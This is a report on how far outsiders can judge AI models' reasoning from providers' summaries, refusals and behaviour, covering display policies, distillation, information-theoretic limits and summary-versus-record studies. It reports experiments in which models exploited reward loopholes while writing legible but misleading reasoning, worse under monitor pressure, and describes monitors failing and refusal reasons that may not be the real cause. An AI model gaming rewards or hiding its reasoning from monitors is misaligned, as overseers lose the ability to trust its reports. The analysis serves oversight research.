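# What Outsiders Can Validly Conclude from Summarized or Concealed Model Reasoning

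## What model providers show of a model's reasoning, and what they withhold

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since 2024, the leading AI companies have trained their models to write at length before they answer. In this preliminary text, which researchers call the chain of thought or reasoning trace, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks an intermediate result, and sometimes drops the approach and starts again. This improves performance on mathematics, programming and long tasks. Because the text is readable and comes before the answer, it is also an obvious place to look for why a model did something.

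Model providers, the companies that run the models and decide what others see of them, mostly keep the raw trace (the chain of thought exactly as the model wrote it) to themselves. Anthropic does this with Claude, OpenAI with its GPT models, and Google with Gemini. An outsider, meaning anyone without the provider's access to the model's weights, logs and raw traces, works instead from a summary written by another model, a refusal message, or the model's behavior. People draw conclusions from all of these about how models deliberate and how their safety mechanisms work. How far those conclusions hold up depends a good deal on where in the system the evidence came from.

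### One request from start to finish

*Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, gives an example in which a developer asks Claude Opus 5.5 for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462.

The request enters the model as numbers. Many layers of arithmetic turn these into activations, which are intermediate values that are not text, and the last layer yields a probability for each possible next token. The system picks a token, appends it and runs the arithmetic again. The tokens generated before the answer make up the raw trace. A different model, which the developer did not choose, then condenses this trace into a summary. In the example, the summary has five short lines: a note to use Euclid's algorithm, three divisions with remainder, and the result, 21. The original model never receives this summary and writes its answer with access to its full trace.

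The developer gets back the summary, the answer, and a signature, which is a long string containing an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer's program has to send that string back unchanged in some later turns so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. The developer's machine therefore holds the full reasoning, but only Anthropic can read it. Anthropic charges for every token of the full reasoning, so the number of tokens billed does not match the number displayed.

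A developer who sees a tidy five-line summary of Euclid's algorithm cannot tell whether the raw trace was just as tidy or contained a mistake in the second division and a correction two lines later.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, sort the available evidence into four access tiers by how close it is to the computation. Tier I is the internal computation, meaning activations and the causal pathways through them. Tier II is the raw trace. Tier III is a processed trace, such as a provider's summary, and Tier IV is the explanation a user finds in an interface or a report. Each step away from Tier I can remove or add information. A summarizer may cut the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader would need to judge how confident the model was, and it may make the reasoning look more coherent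 than it was. Li and colleagues list these as possible problems, but their experiments cover only Tiers I and II. Finding out how often real summaries have these problems requires studies that compare summaries directly with raw traces.

### Visible, faithful, monitorable

The tiers describe what someone has looked at, but not what they then claim. For the claims, Li and colleagues distinguish several properties that discussions of chain of thought tend to conflate.

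Visibility is whether any reasoning is on display at all. It is a fact about disclosure and implies nothing about accuracy. Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Li and colleagues set a demanding test for it: the activations must encode the content of the reasoning step, and that encoding must help to cause the output. Monitorability is whether a given reader or program can detect a given behavior from the evidence in front of it, more accurately than some simple baseline and on cases it has not met before. A trace can therefore be monitorable for an expert and useless to a layman. (They add a fourth property, whether one can pin the behavior on some compact part of the network, which matters mainly to people with Tier I access.)

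One of their experiments shows that a model's reasoning can be fully visible and still be hard to monitor. They gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's full reasoning about whether the code had a security flaw, that model's final answer, and the reference answer. The jury had to grade the analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the smallest of the three models under study, the jury agreed with the human label in 42% of cases, while a baseline of always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, the model had argued that null characters inside a string would make a length function undercount and so cause an overflow. The jury accepted this argument, but two human reviewers rejected it because the copying functions stop at the same null character as the length function. The held-out set had only 59 tasks, so the percentages are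 imprecise, but the jury fell below the baseline for all three models.

The second experiment had the opposite result. A monitor correctly distinguished cases where a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer from cases where it had not. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success is no evidence that the trace helped. Anyone who reports predicting a model's behavior by reading its reasoning should also check how well the final answer alone predicts it. Whether the trace is faithful is a separate question with its own experimental literature.

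### The display rules

The three large providers have settled on much the same arrangement.

| | Raw trace | Summary | Hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No setting returns it | On request for newer models; by default for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Customer pays for all of them |
| OpenAI | The API does not expose it | On request; the newest models may require a verified organization | Customer pays for all of them and sees the count |
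| Google | The API returns only a summary | On request | Customer pays for all of them and sees the count |

(An API is the interface through which a developer's program calls the model.)

On Anthropic's newer models, the thinking field arrives empty unless the developer asks for a summary. Anthropic says the main benefit is that the answer starts to appear sooner. An outsider can still tell whether the model reasoned, because no thinking block arrives when it skips reasoning on a simple request, and can estimate from the bill how much reasoning took place. A trial setting also returns short progress notes between the steps of a long task, for instance that the model has found where an expired token goes unrefreshed and is now editing the file. On several models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, developers can no longer switch reasoning off, though they can still turn the effort down.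 Researchers therefore can't run the same request with and without a chain of thought and compare the results, which is an experiment many would try first.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, documentation from the period of GPT-5.5, shows a sample response with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are hidden reasoning, so the customer in this example can read about a seventh of the output tokens they pay for. The same page includes a sample summary for a request to name the capital of France. The summary has several first-person sentences, including the thought that "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm", while the answer is a single plain sentence. OpenAI calls the component that writes these summaries a summarizer. The "I" in them is the summarizer's phrasing, so a reader who quotes it as the model's own words mistakes Tier III for Tier II.

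Google goes further than its competitors in recommending summaries as evidence. It advises developers who get an unexpected response to study Gemini's thought summaries to see how the model broke down the task and reached its conclusion. The summaries can show this only if they accurately reflect the raw trace and the raw trace accurately reflects the computation. The advice may well be good for debugging, because developers can try a fix and find out at once whether it worked, but a researcher writing about how Gemini reasons usually has no such quick test.

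Developers may also receive no summary even when they request one. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, customers complained that they had requested summaries from o3 and received none. Someone describing the position inside the company replied that this was known and expected under certain conditions, particularly when the request gives the model tools. In *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of its documentation, Google warns developers to expect thought blocks with an empty or missing summary, and some kinds of content, such as images, may have none. A missing summary is therefore poor evidence that the model did not reason, and a collection of summaries may systematically leave out certain kinds of task.

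Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone with the hardware can run them and record every token. A participant in another forum thread, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, notes that OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, gives full access to its reasoning text, while the company's hosted models hide theirs. The jury experiment above used open-weight models because their full reasoning is visible, and the researchers could also access the activations. Much of what outsiders know about raw traces comes from models like these. Applying it to Claude or GPT requires assuming that models from different companies with different training reason in similar ways, and the display rules make that assumption hard to check.

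### How the rules changed

OpenAI hid the raw trace of its first reasoning model, o1, from its release in September 2024. ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary instead. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full thinking, although AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* mentions a special block for passages that the system redacted. Anthropic switched to summaries with Claude 4, three months later.

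In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation still told customers who needed the full thinking output of Claude 4 models, in what it called rare cases, to contact the sales team. It also warned that the way it summarized might change. A difference between this year's summaries and last year's may therefore come from the summarizer and have nothing to do with the model under study. In one documented example, the first few lines of the thinking text are more detailed than the rest on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, while for Claude Mythos Preview the summarizer condenses from the first token. Someone comparing the openings of the two sets of summaries would find the newer model's terser and could wrongly attribute the difference to the model.

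During 2026 Anthropic made the empty field the default, beginning with Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

### Why providers conceal the trace

Providers now most often cite distillation as their reason for withholding reasoning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines distillation as training a secondary model on an originator model's outputs so that it learns to replicate the originator's knowledge and capabilities. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when rivals do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

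Raw traces are especially valuable as training material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes the protected reasoning as the model's internal record for working through a task and warns that this record can reveal information withheld from the final answer. If that is right, someone who sees only the answers is missing information relevant to how the model reached them.

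Both companies have measured what the trace is worth to a copyist. OpenAI published its results in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the figures. OpenAI took one student model and trained one copy of it on full traces from a much stronger teacher and another copy on the summaries that users see. The tasks were programming and defensive security work. After a light round of further training, with the largest allowance of reasoning at test time, the students scored as follows on two tests of security skill:

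| | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Anthropic found a similar gap in programming. According to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

These experiments were about copying, but they also show how much Tier II differs from Tier III. The raw trace contains something useful to a student model that is lost in the summary. It is unclear what is lost, and it may be just length and worked detail rather than the hidden motives a safety researcher would look for. One of OpenAI's results is some evidence for this. When OpenAI allowed the students only a small amount of reasoning at test time, the order on ExploitBench reversed, with 18.0% for the student trained on summaries and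 13.6% for the one trained on full traces. This would be expected if the full traces had mainly taught the student to reason at length, though OpenAI did not test this explanation.

Providers present distillation as both a safety problem and a commercial one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that copied models come close to the frontier in ability but are released without matching safeguards, which could do serious harm in biology and cybersecurity. It also says that copying lets rivals imitate frontier capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), attributes the concern to intensifying competition between the United States and China. Outsiders can't weigh these motives against each other, but they don't need to in order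 to interpret the evidence. Anthropic's documentation justifies summaries with the more general phrase "preventing misuse", which probably includes preventing distillation.

OpenAI gave a different reason earlier, when it launched o1. It hoped to monitor its models by reading their chains of thought, so the models had to be free to write them without being trained to comply with policy or please the user in that text. Companies don't want to show customers such text. If they did, complaints about ugly or alarming passages would create pressure to train the model to write a more polished trace. OpenAI also cited competitive advantage. The argument about pressure is reasonable, but outsiders have to trust that a company that hides the trace has in fact avoided training it this way.

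### Objections

Customers object on practical grounds. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) writes as a developer that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an autonomous agent has been doing. He grants that the chain of thought is not always reliable, but argues that it is often the first sign that a process is going wrong, and that without it a bad process runs longer before anybody stops it. He offers no figures. His case is strongest for agents that can do damage quickly. It is weaker where a summary or a progress note would have given the same warning, though customers cannot find out whether it would have.

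The defenses also create problems for legitimate users, which the companies partly acknowledge. 许 reports that Anthropic's measures forced some developers to rework their software, that its filters block under 0.1% of legitimate requests, and that customers still pay for blocked requests. At OpenAI, as 日本時事新聞 describes the new rules, a developer who edits an earlier part of a conversation loses the reasoning that came after it, and the model has to start its reasoning over. This adds expense for businesses and prevents researchers from holding the hidden reasoning fixed while changing a single earlier message to see whether the answer changes. OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, also forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning, even by people who train no model of their own, so an academic who tried to extract the original reasoning to check a summary against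 it would be breaking the rules.

The providers' reasons don't require quite so much secrecy toward researchers. Distillation takes a large number of outputs. Anthropic counted the exchanges involved in millions, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI worries about full traces changing hands in large quantities, whereas Li and colleagues used 200 outputs for their security study. Providers are under pressure to make traces look good because millions of customers read them, and a few dozen researchers under a confidentiality agreement would hardly add to that pressure. Providers can fairly answer that a researcher's account looks much like one of the 24,000 fraudulent ones until somebody has vetted it. That is a reason to vet researchers, and Anthropic's old arrangement with its sales team suggests that a provider can release full traces to selected customers when it chooses to.

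## What logic and probability allow an outsider to infer

Mathematics alone limits what anyone can learn from a summary, a refusal or a record of behavior, no matter how honest the provider or how clever the reader.

### How much a summary can contain

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss that nobody has looked at holds one bit. The mutual information between two quantities, I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves a result about it that bears directly on summaries, the data-processing inequality. Suppose that X influences Y, and that some process then makes Z from Y without consulting X again. In that case

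I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z).

The proof is short. Z is produced only from Y and perhaps some randomness, so someone who has both Y and Z knows no more about X than someone who has only Y. Taking Y away from the person who has both cannot, on average, reduce their uncertainty about X.

A summary written from the raw trace alone cannot contain more information about the model's computation than the trace does. If the trace leaves out the real reason for an answer and the summary supplies one, that reason is a guess.

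The inequality applies only when the summarizer has nothing but the trace, so it isn't guaranteed when the summarizer also reads the prompt. Suppose a user asks which of two drugs is safer and the trace reads only "the second one". The trace alone doesn't identify the drug, but a summarizer with the prompt can name it. Tulsiani gives the extreme case, in which two independent coin tosses carry no information about each other, but anyone who also knows whether they match can work out one from the other. The mutual information then rises from zero to one bit. An outsider who wrote the prompt gains nothing from this, since they could have looked up the second drug themselves. Once the prompt is fixed and known, the inequality applies again. The exception matters when the provider adds instructions that the user never sees, because a summary might then reveal something about them.

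The inequality also allows a summary to keep everything relevant to a particular question. To estimate how biased a coin is, the number of heads in a hundred tosses is as good as the full list, and statisticians call such a figure a sufficient statistic. But the number of heads is almost no help in telling whether they came in streaks. The five-line summary of Euclid's algorithm may similarly be sufficient for identifying which method the model used, but not for checking whether it made mistakes. An outsider who calls a summary accurate should therefore name the question it is accurate enough to answer.

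### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real summarizer. A researcher wants to know whether a model considered, in one run, that it might be in a test. Before seeing any evidence, the researcher puts the probability at 10%. The raw trace contains a mention of this possibility with probability 0.6 if the model considered it and 0.02 if it did not. The summarizer keeps a mention with probability 0.3, and if the trace has none, it adds one with probability 0.005.

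A mention can reach the summary in two ways, through the trace or through invention. If the model did consider a test, the probability is

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.182.

If it did not, the probability is

0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0109.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is about 16.7. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Prior odds of 1 to 9 therefore become 16.7 to 9, a probability of about 65%. The other cases work the same way.

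| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace mentions a test | 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 | 77% |
| Raw trace does not | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 4.3% |
| Summary mentions a test | 0.182 | 0.0109 | 16.7 | 65% |
| Summary does not | 0.818 | 0.9891 | 0.83 | 8.4% |

A mention of a suspected test in the summary is still strong evidence that the model suspected one, but the lack of a mention is very weak evidence that it didn't. The probability that the model suspected a test falls by more than half when the raw trace doesn't mention one, but barely changes when the summary doesn't. An outsider who reads a hundred summaries, finds no mention of tests and concludes that the model never suspected one is relying on the weakest evidence in the table.

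The result is also sensitive to the invention rate. Even at half a percent, invention accounts for nearly half of the mentions that appear when the hypothesis is false. At 2%, a mention in the summary would raise the probability to only 45%. Someone who sees only summaries cannot observe either rate.

The researcher starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty. On average, the trace removes 0.17 bits and the summary removes 0.04. Someone who always guesses "no" is wrong 10% of the time. The best possible use of the trace reduces this to 5.8%, and the best possible use of the summary reduces it only to 9.2%.

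With more than two hypotheses, Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani also proves, sets a minimum error rate for any reader. Suppose a model might have used any of eight equally likely strategies, and the summary carries one bit of information about which one it used. Then any method of reading the summary picks the wrong strategy at least 37% of the time.

### Why more summaries do not cure a filter

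Repeating the run reduces the effect of random errors. If the model suspects a test in every run or in none, and the trace and summarizer errors are independent across runs, then finding no mention of suspicion in five summaries is slightly stronger evidence that the model had none than finding no mention in one trace.

Collecting more summaries does not correct for a systematic filter. Suppose an outsider collects millions of summaries from different runs and finds that 2.8% mention a test, the rate the example above would produce. That figure is practically exact, but the share of raw traces that mention a test depends on how often the summarizer keeps a mention. If it keeps 60% of them, about 3.9% of traces mention a test. If it keeps 10%, about 24% do. Both cases produce the same 2.8%, so another million summaries would only make that figure more precise. A few hundred traces paired with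 their summaries would help far more. If the summarizer drops every mention and never invents one, each summary has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so no number of summaries gives any evidence about whether the traces mention a test.

Researchers who have the raw trace face a similar problem when they study causes. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a common experiment in which researchers add a hint to a prompt, such as a suggested answer, and test whether a monitor reading the trace can detect its influence. Some models would have given the suggested answer anyway. If a model gives it in 50% of runs with the hint and 20% without, the hint need account for only 60 of every 100 matching answers, since the other 40 could have come anyway. If the monitor flags 70 of those 100, it may have caught all 60 that the hint caused, or only 30 of them along with all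 40 of the others. Its true detection rate is therefore between 50% and 100%.

Fu and colleagues prove bounds of this form and point out that the gap between the upper and lower bounds can remain even with unlimited samples. It closes when the model never gives the suggested answer without the hint. The gap can also change a conclusion. After one kind of training, a small Qwen model's score on a logic task rose by 12.45 points when they used the upper bound and fell by 6.22 points when they used the lower bound.

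### Whether a reader can use what is there

The data-processing inequality concerns what an ideal reader could extract, and real readers extract less. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, separate the ideal reader from the real one. They take a prompt X, a trace Z, an output O, and an attribute Y of the output that a monitor should detect, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They define uplift as the gain in accuracy when an ideal monitor predicts Y from the prompt and trace rather than from the prompt alone. They prove that uplift lies between zero and √(2·I(Y;Z|X)), where I(Y;Z|X) is the information that the trace adds about Y once the prompt is known, so there is no uplift when the trace adds no such information.

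The formula gives an upper bound on how much the raw trace can improve accuracy, and this bound is often very high. In the worked example, the bound is 49 percentage points, but the actual gain is about four. A trace can therefore contain a lot of information without helping a monitor much.

The information may also be irrelevant to Y. Anwar and colleagues split what the trace reveals about the output into a part that concerns Y and a part that does not. A trace might let a reader predict a program's variable names and general structure without showing whether the program cheats. So even if a model needed its chain of thought to solve a problem, the trace may not help anyone monitor the behavior they care about.

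Practical monitors lose accuracy for two further reasons. One is the information gap, where the monitor misjudges what the model will do after a given piece of reasoning. The other is elicitation error, where the monitor would fail to recognize the attribute in the output even if it predicted that output perfectly. The jury's failure in Li and colleagues' security study looks like elicitation error, since the jury even had the reference answer. A better monitor, or more time to think, might fix that. To address the information gap, Anwar and colleagues suggest using the model itself as the monitor, since it predicts its own outputs correctly by construction. If the trace is hidden, only the provider can do this. An outsider with a summary has to guess how both the model and the summarizer behave.

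Experiments by Anwar and colleagues also bear on OpenAI's argument for hiding o1's reasoning, that traces stay informative if nobody trains them to look good. They trained small Qwen models on tasks with a built-in loophole. In one, any negative number earned the same reward as the correct answer to a hard mathematics problem. They did not train the trace to look good, but in that task and one other it became misleading anyway. The model wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that used the loophole. Adding a reward for satisfying a monitor made this worse.

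Another language model graded the final traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (how completely they accounted for the answer). On a programming task, the model trained on task reward alone scored 4.0 for legibility but 0.81 for coverage, so legibility is evidently a poor guide to completeness. The models had seven billion parameters and the environments were designed to elicit misbehavior, so the result proves that legible traces can be incomplete but doesn't show how often they are in commercial systems.

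The theory treats Y as a property of the output. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis extends to properties of the computation or of the model itself, such as situational awareness. Whether a model suspected a test is that kind of property. The data-processing inequality still applies to it, but the theory's distinction between useful and useless information may not.

### Different machines with the same behavior

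An outsider who distrusts summaries can study behavior instead. Edward Moore's *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) established the classic limit on this approach. Moore considered a machine with a finite number of internal states and an experimenter who can feed it symbols and record its output but can't open it. He proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment, there is a different machine that would have produced the same record, and that some other experiment would tell the two apart.

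Suppose a machine has printed 0 in response to each of a thousand inputs. It may always print 0, or it may count to a thousand and print 1 on the next input. Testing two thousand inputs would rule out the second possibility, but not a machine that counts to two thousand before printing 1.

An outsider can infer more about a machine if they know how many states it has. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Automata, experiments with*, if a machine has r distinguishable states, then for any given pair of states, some experiment of r − 1 inputs can tell them apart. If the number of states is unknown, no algorithm is guaranteed to identify the machine, although experimenters can still identify many such machines in practice.

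A language model running on real hardware has a finite number of states, but nobody can test it exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts, and a model might behave differently on any one of them. A tester can put statistical bounds on rare behavior over a defined range of prompts, which is a weaker kind of conclusion. Hosted models also depart from Moore's assumptions in ways that make identification harder, because they choose tokens partly at random and the provider can replace the model between experiments.

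A model's behavior can establish that it computes the right answer, but not how it does so. No experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish two machines that give the same output for every possible input. For example, one may find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by Euclid's algorithm and the other by factoring both numbers. The number of hidden tokens billed may give a clue, but only where the methods use different numbers of tokens.

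### False reasons for a refusal

When a system gives a reason for refusing a request, that reason may not be what caused the refusal. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) ask whether a customer can check such a reason from outside. They describe a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin color but cites a more acceptable reason, such as their shoes.

A remote service can do the same thing systematically. It makes its real decision using any information it likes, including features it wants to hide. It then constructs a substitute rule that uses only legitimate features and gives the same decision in this case, and explains that rule instead. Suitable rules are easy to find, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules over the legitimate features give the same decision in any particular case. A customer who is told they were turned away for wearing white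 shoes can confirm that their shoes are white and that they were turned away. Both facts are consistent with the stated reason, so the customer cannot detect the lie from a single explanation.

A second case might show that a stated reason is false. If one person is turned away for wearing white shoes and another in the same shoes gets in, the shoes were not the reason, or at least not the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs an incoherent pair if they match on every legitimate feature but receive different decisions. They prove that a service has at least one such pair if and only if it relies on a hidden feature. Finding a pair therefore proves that the service relies on a hidden feature, but failing to find one after some number of attempts does not prove that the service is honest.

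To measure how hard it is to find two applicants who differ only in sensitive features but get different credit decisions, researchers trained 30 small neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers. They treated four features as sensitive, replaced those values in real customers' records with other customers' values, and counted how often the decision changed. It changed in 4.25% of cases when they swapped all four features, and in 0.27% when they swapped only the one for sex and marital status. They reported that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding a changed decision. Those figures correspond to 99.9% confidence, and 99% takes about 107 and 1,700. Either way, a tester has to send hundreds of nearly identical requests, and the service can limit or block anyone who does.

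Similarly, when a language model refuses a request and cites biological risk, the refusal could come from a filter that assesses biological risk or from one that reacts to a single word. Matched-prompt tests try to separate the two by changing the word while keeping the content the same. They also catch wrong reasons that were not meant to deceive, such as when a model writes a plausible explanation for a decision that a separate filter made.

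Testing a model involves two complications that do not arise with the bank. First, models sample their tokens at random, so the same prompt can be refused once and answered the next time. One incoherent pair therefore proves nothing, and the tester needs to find a difference in refusal rates. Second, the method works only on reasons specific enough to imply something about other cases. "No white shoes" implies something about the next person in the queue, but "I can't help with that" implies nothing about the next request, so no pair of cases can contradict it.

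### Reading silence

When a company hides its models' reasoning, people suspect that it has something to hide. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives a precise economic version of this argument. It describes a seller of closed boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", the box must contain exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label is empty. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with the label, so the seller does best by disclosing the exact number.

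Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misreport them. This argument is usually called unraveling. As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes it, the firm with the best news discloses it, so the firm with the second-best news looks worse than it is unless it also discloses, and so on for each remaining firm.

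The argument that silence implies the worst does not apply to AI companies, because its conditions do not hold for them. A lecture handout from Northwestern Kellogg singles out two of these conditions as rather strong: that sellers always know their own quality, and that disclosure costs nothing. Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of course slides, concludes that when either condition fails, buyers can no longer assume that silence means the worst.

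Rivals can train on disclosed raw traces, so even a model provider whose traces were spotless would have a commercial reason to hide them. The provider also doesn't know everything its traces contain, because its staff can have read only a tiny fraction of them. An outsider has no independent way to check that what the company calls a raw trace is raw, whereas Grossman's buyer can open the box and count. It is also unclear what counts as good news, since a trace in which the model wonders whether it is being tested may alarm a customer but please a researcher who wants such thoughts in the open.

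How much an outsider can infer from a company's silence depends heavily on the cost of publishing traces, which can deter even companies whose traces are clean. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's traces contain something damaging, and that a company with damaging traces never publishes them. If every company with clean traces published, silence would raise that chance to 100%, as in the apple example. If half of them published, silence would raise it to 18%, and if only one in twenty did, to 10.5%. All three large providers are silent, so the present situation is probably closest to the last case. Milgrom calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally probable under every hypothesis, and a policy of silence that everyone follows comes close to that.

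This doesn't mean outsiders should give silent companies the benefit of the doubt. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* covers a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin in which senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Judging by the headline, receivers may be too trusting. Penalizing silence is not a simple remedy. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) analyzes a model in which a seller discloses an estimate of an asset's value less often when the damages for withholding it are larger.

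A summary's silence on a topic becomes more informative as the conditions come closer to holding. A provider could count how often its summarizer omits or invents mentions of a topic, and publish the rates without releasing any traces. An independent auditor could check the count against a sample of traces. Rivals cannot train a model on error rates, so concern about distillation would not explain a provider's decision to withhold these figures.

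## Studies that compare reasoning summaries with other records

Until providers publish such rates, outsiders can estimate them only by comparing summaries with some other record of the same decision, and few have tried. The largest comparison is in an appendix to a study of how well AI models run a business.

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulation to test whether language models respond to consequences that take weeks to appear, such as restaurants ordering less after several incomplete deliveries. The model buys produce for a wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. Each simulated morning begins a new conversation, so the model carries over only what it has written in a notebook. It looks up sales records, compares suppliers' offers and places orders. Sixteen models completed 859 scored quarters and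 produced 208,012 pieces of reasoning text. Most of the proprietary models returned summaries of their reasoning, while DeepSeek's model returned its raw trace.

### Invented events

Bansal and colleagues found that 0.35% of the summaries, about 1 in 290, included events that had nothing to do with the task. The rate was 1 in 150 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and 1 in 32 for the Muse family of models. In one case, a tool had rejected a request because it contained a stray argument, which is a routine programming error. The summary of that step included the claim that the model had "generated some disallowed content". A researcher studying safety mechanisms could easily take that line as evidence that a filter had intervened.

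These rates are low for a single summary, but they add up over a long task. The archive averages 242 pieces of reasoning text per quarter. At 1 in 150, an average quarter would contain one or two invented events, and at 1 in 32 it would contain seven or eight.

The appendix does not explain how the researchers detected the inventions. They had no raw traces for the closed models, so they could not rule out that the summarizer had copied some odd claims from the traces. They could also have missed inventions that fit the context, such as a comparison of two suppliers, which would be harder to notice than a mention of disallowed content in a simulation about vegetables. The true rate of invention could therefore be lower or higher than 0.35%, though higher seems more likely.

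The worked example in the previous section assumed that a summarizer invents a mention of a suspected test 0.5% of the time. The measured rates are about that size, but they cover all kinds of off-task events, so the rate for any one topic is presumably lower.

### Missing reasons

The same appendix reports a much larger problem with omissions. In 91 stocking decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra had held back an order and written the reason in its notebook. The summaries explained none of these decisions, whereas DeepSeek's raw traces explained the decision in 43 of 45 cases.

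The gap is too wide to be due to chance, but the summarizer may not have caused all of it. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the raw traces behind the 91 decisions, and the reason may have been missing from them too. The model could have worked out on Monday why it should buy fewer tomatoes, written the reason down, and followed its note on Tuesday. An accurate summary of Tuesday's reasoning would then contain no reason. DeepSeek's model may be more inclined to restate its reasons each morning. Some of the decisions may also have had no summary. OpenAI's customers have complained that summaries often fail to arrive when a request gives the model tools, as every request in this simulation did.

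If the decisions are independent, a result of 0 out of 91 means the true rate of explanation is probably no more than about 3%. That rate is the share of raw traces that contain the reason multiplied by the share of those reasons that the summarizer keeps. If OpenAI's raw traces contained the reason as often as DeepSeek's did, the summarizer kept it at most about one time in 30. If only a tenth of OpenAI's traces contained it, the summarizer could have kept nearly a third of those reasons and still produced the same result.

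The notebook is also an imperfect standard of comparison, because a model wrote it. Bansal and colleagues found many cases where a model's actions did not match its notebook. In 50 cases, Astra and Sol wrote notes calling for more of a product after weeks in which it was often out of stock, but they raised their orders in only eight of those cases. Astra recorded that broccoli had run out for seven days in a row and planned a modest increase, then kept ordering too little and was out of stock on nine of the next ten days. In a wider audit, nine models bought less than 60% of what their own written forecasts called for in 107 of 136 cases. The reason a model writes in its notebook therefore may or may not be what caused its decision. Bansal and colleagues treat both notebooks and summaries as incomplete records of causes.

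Someone who had only the summaries would still have missed the model's stated reason in all 91 cases, no matter where it was lost.

There is little other direct evidence. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that displayed summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning and sometimes left out its substance or its hedging. Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the key ideas of Claude's thinking, but such a summary may still omit a passing doubt that is minor to a programming task and is what a safety researcher wants to find. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a narrower study by Algaba and colleagues of whether summaries and traces help a reader predict if an answer is correct. How much they helped depended on the reader's ability and on whether the reader could see the prompt.

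### What omissions do to scores

Researchers often turn reasoning text into a score. In an experiment with hints, for example, they might measure faithfulness by how often the reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed the answer. If they only have summaries of the reasoning, the score depends on both the model and the summarizer.

Suppose a model acknowledges the hint in 60% of its raw traces, and the summarizer keeps half of those acknowledgments and adds none. Researchers who see only the summaries would give the model a score of 30%. They would wrongly rank it below an open-weight model that acknowledges the hint in 40% of its traces, which they can read in full. Testing more prompts would not correct this error.

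The same omissions that make a model look less faithful than it is can also make it look more honest. Suppose researchers score honesty by counting traces that contain a plan to mislead the user. If 4% of raw traces contain one and the summarizer again keeps half, the measured rate is 2%. Inventions have the opposite effect on both scores. Researchers who knew how often the summarizer omits and invents such content could correct both scores.

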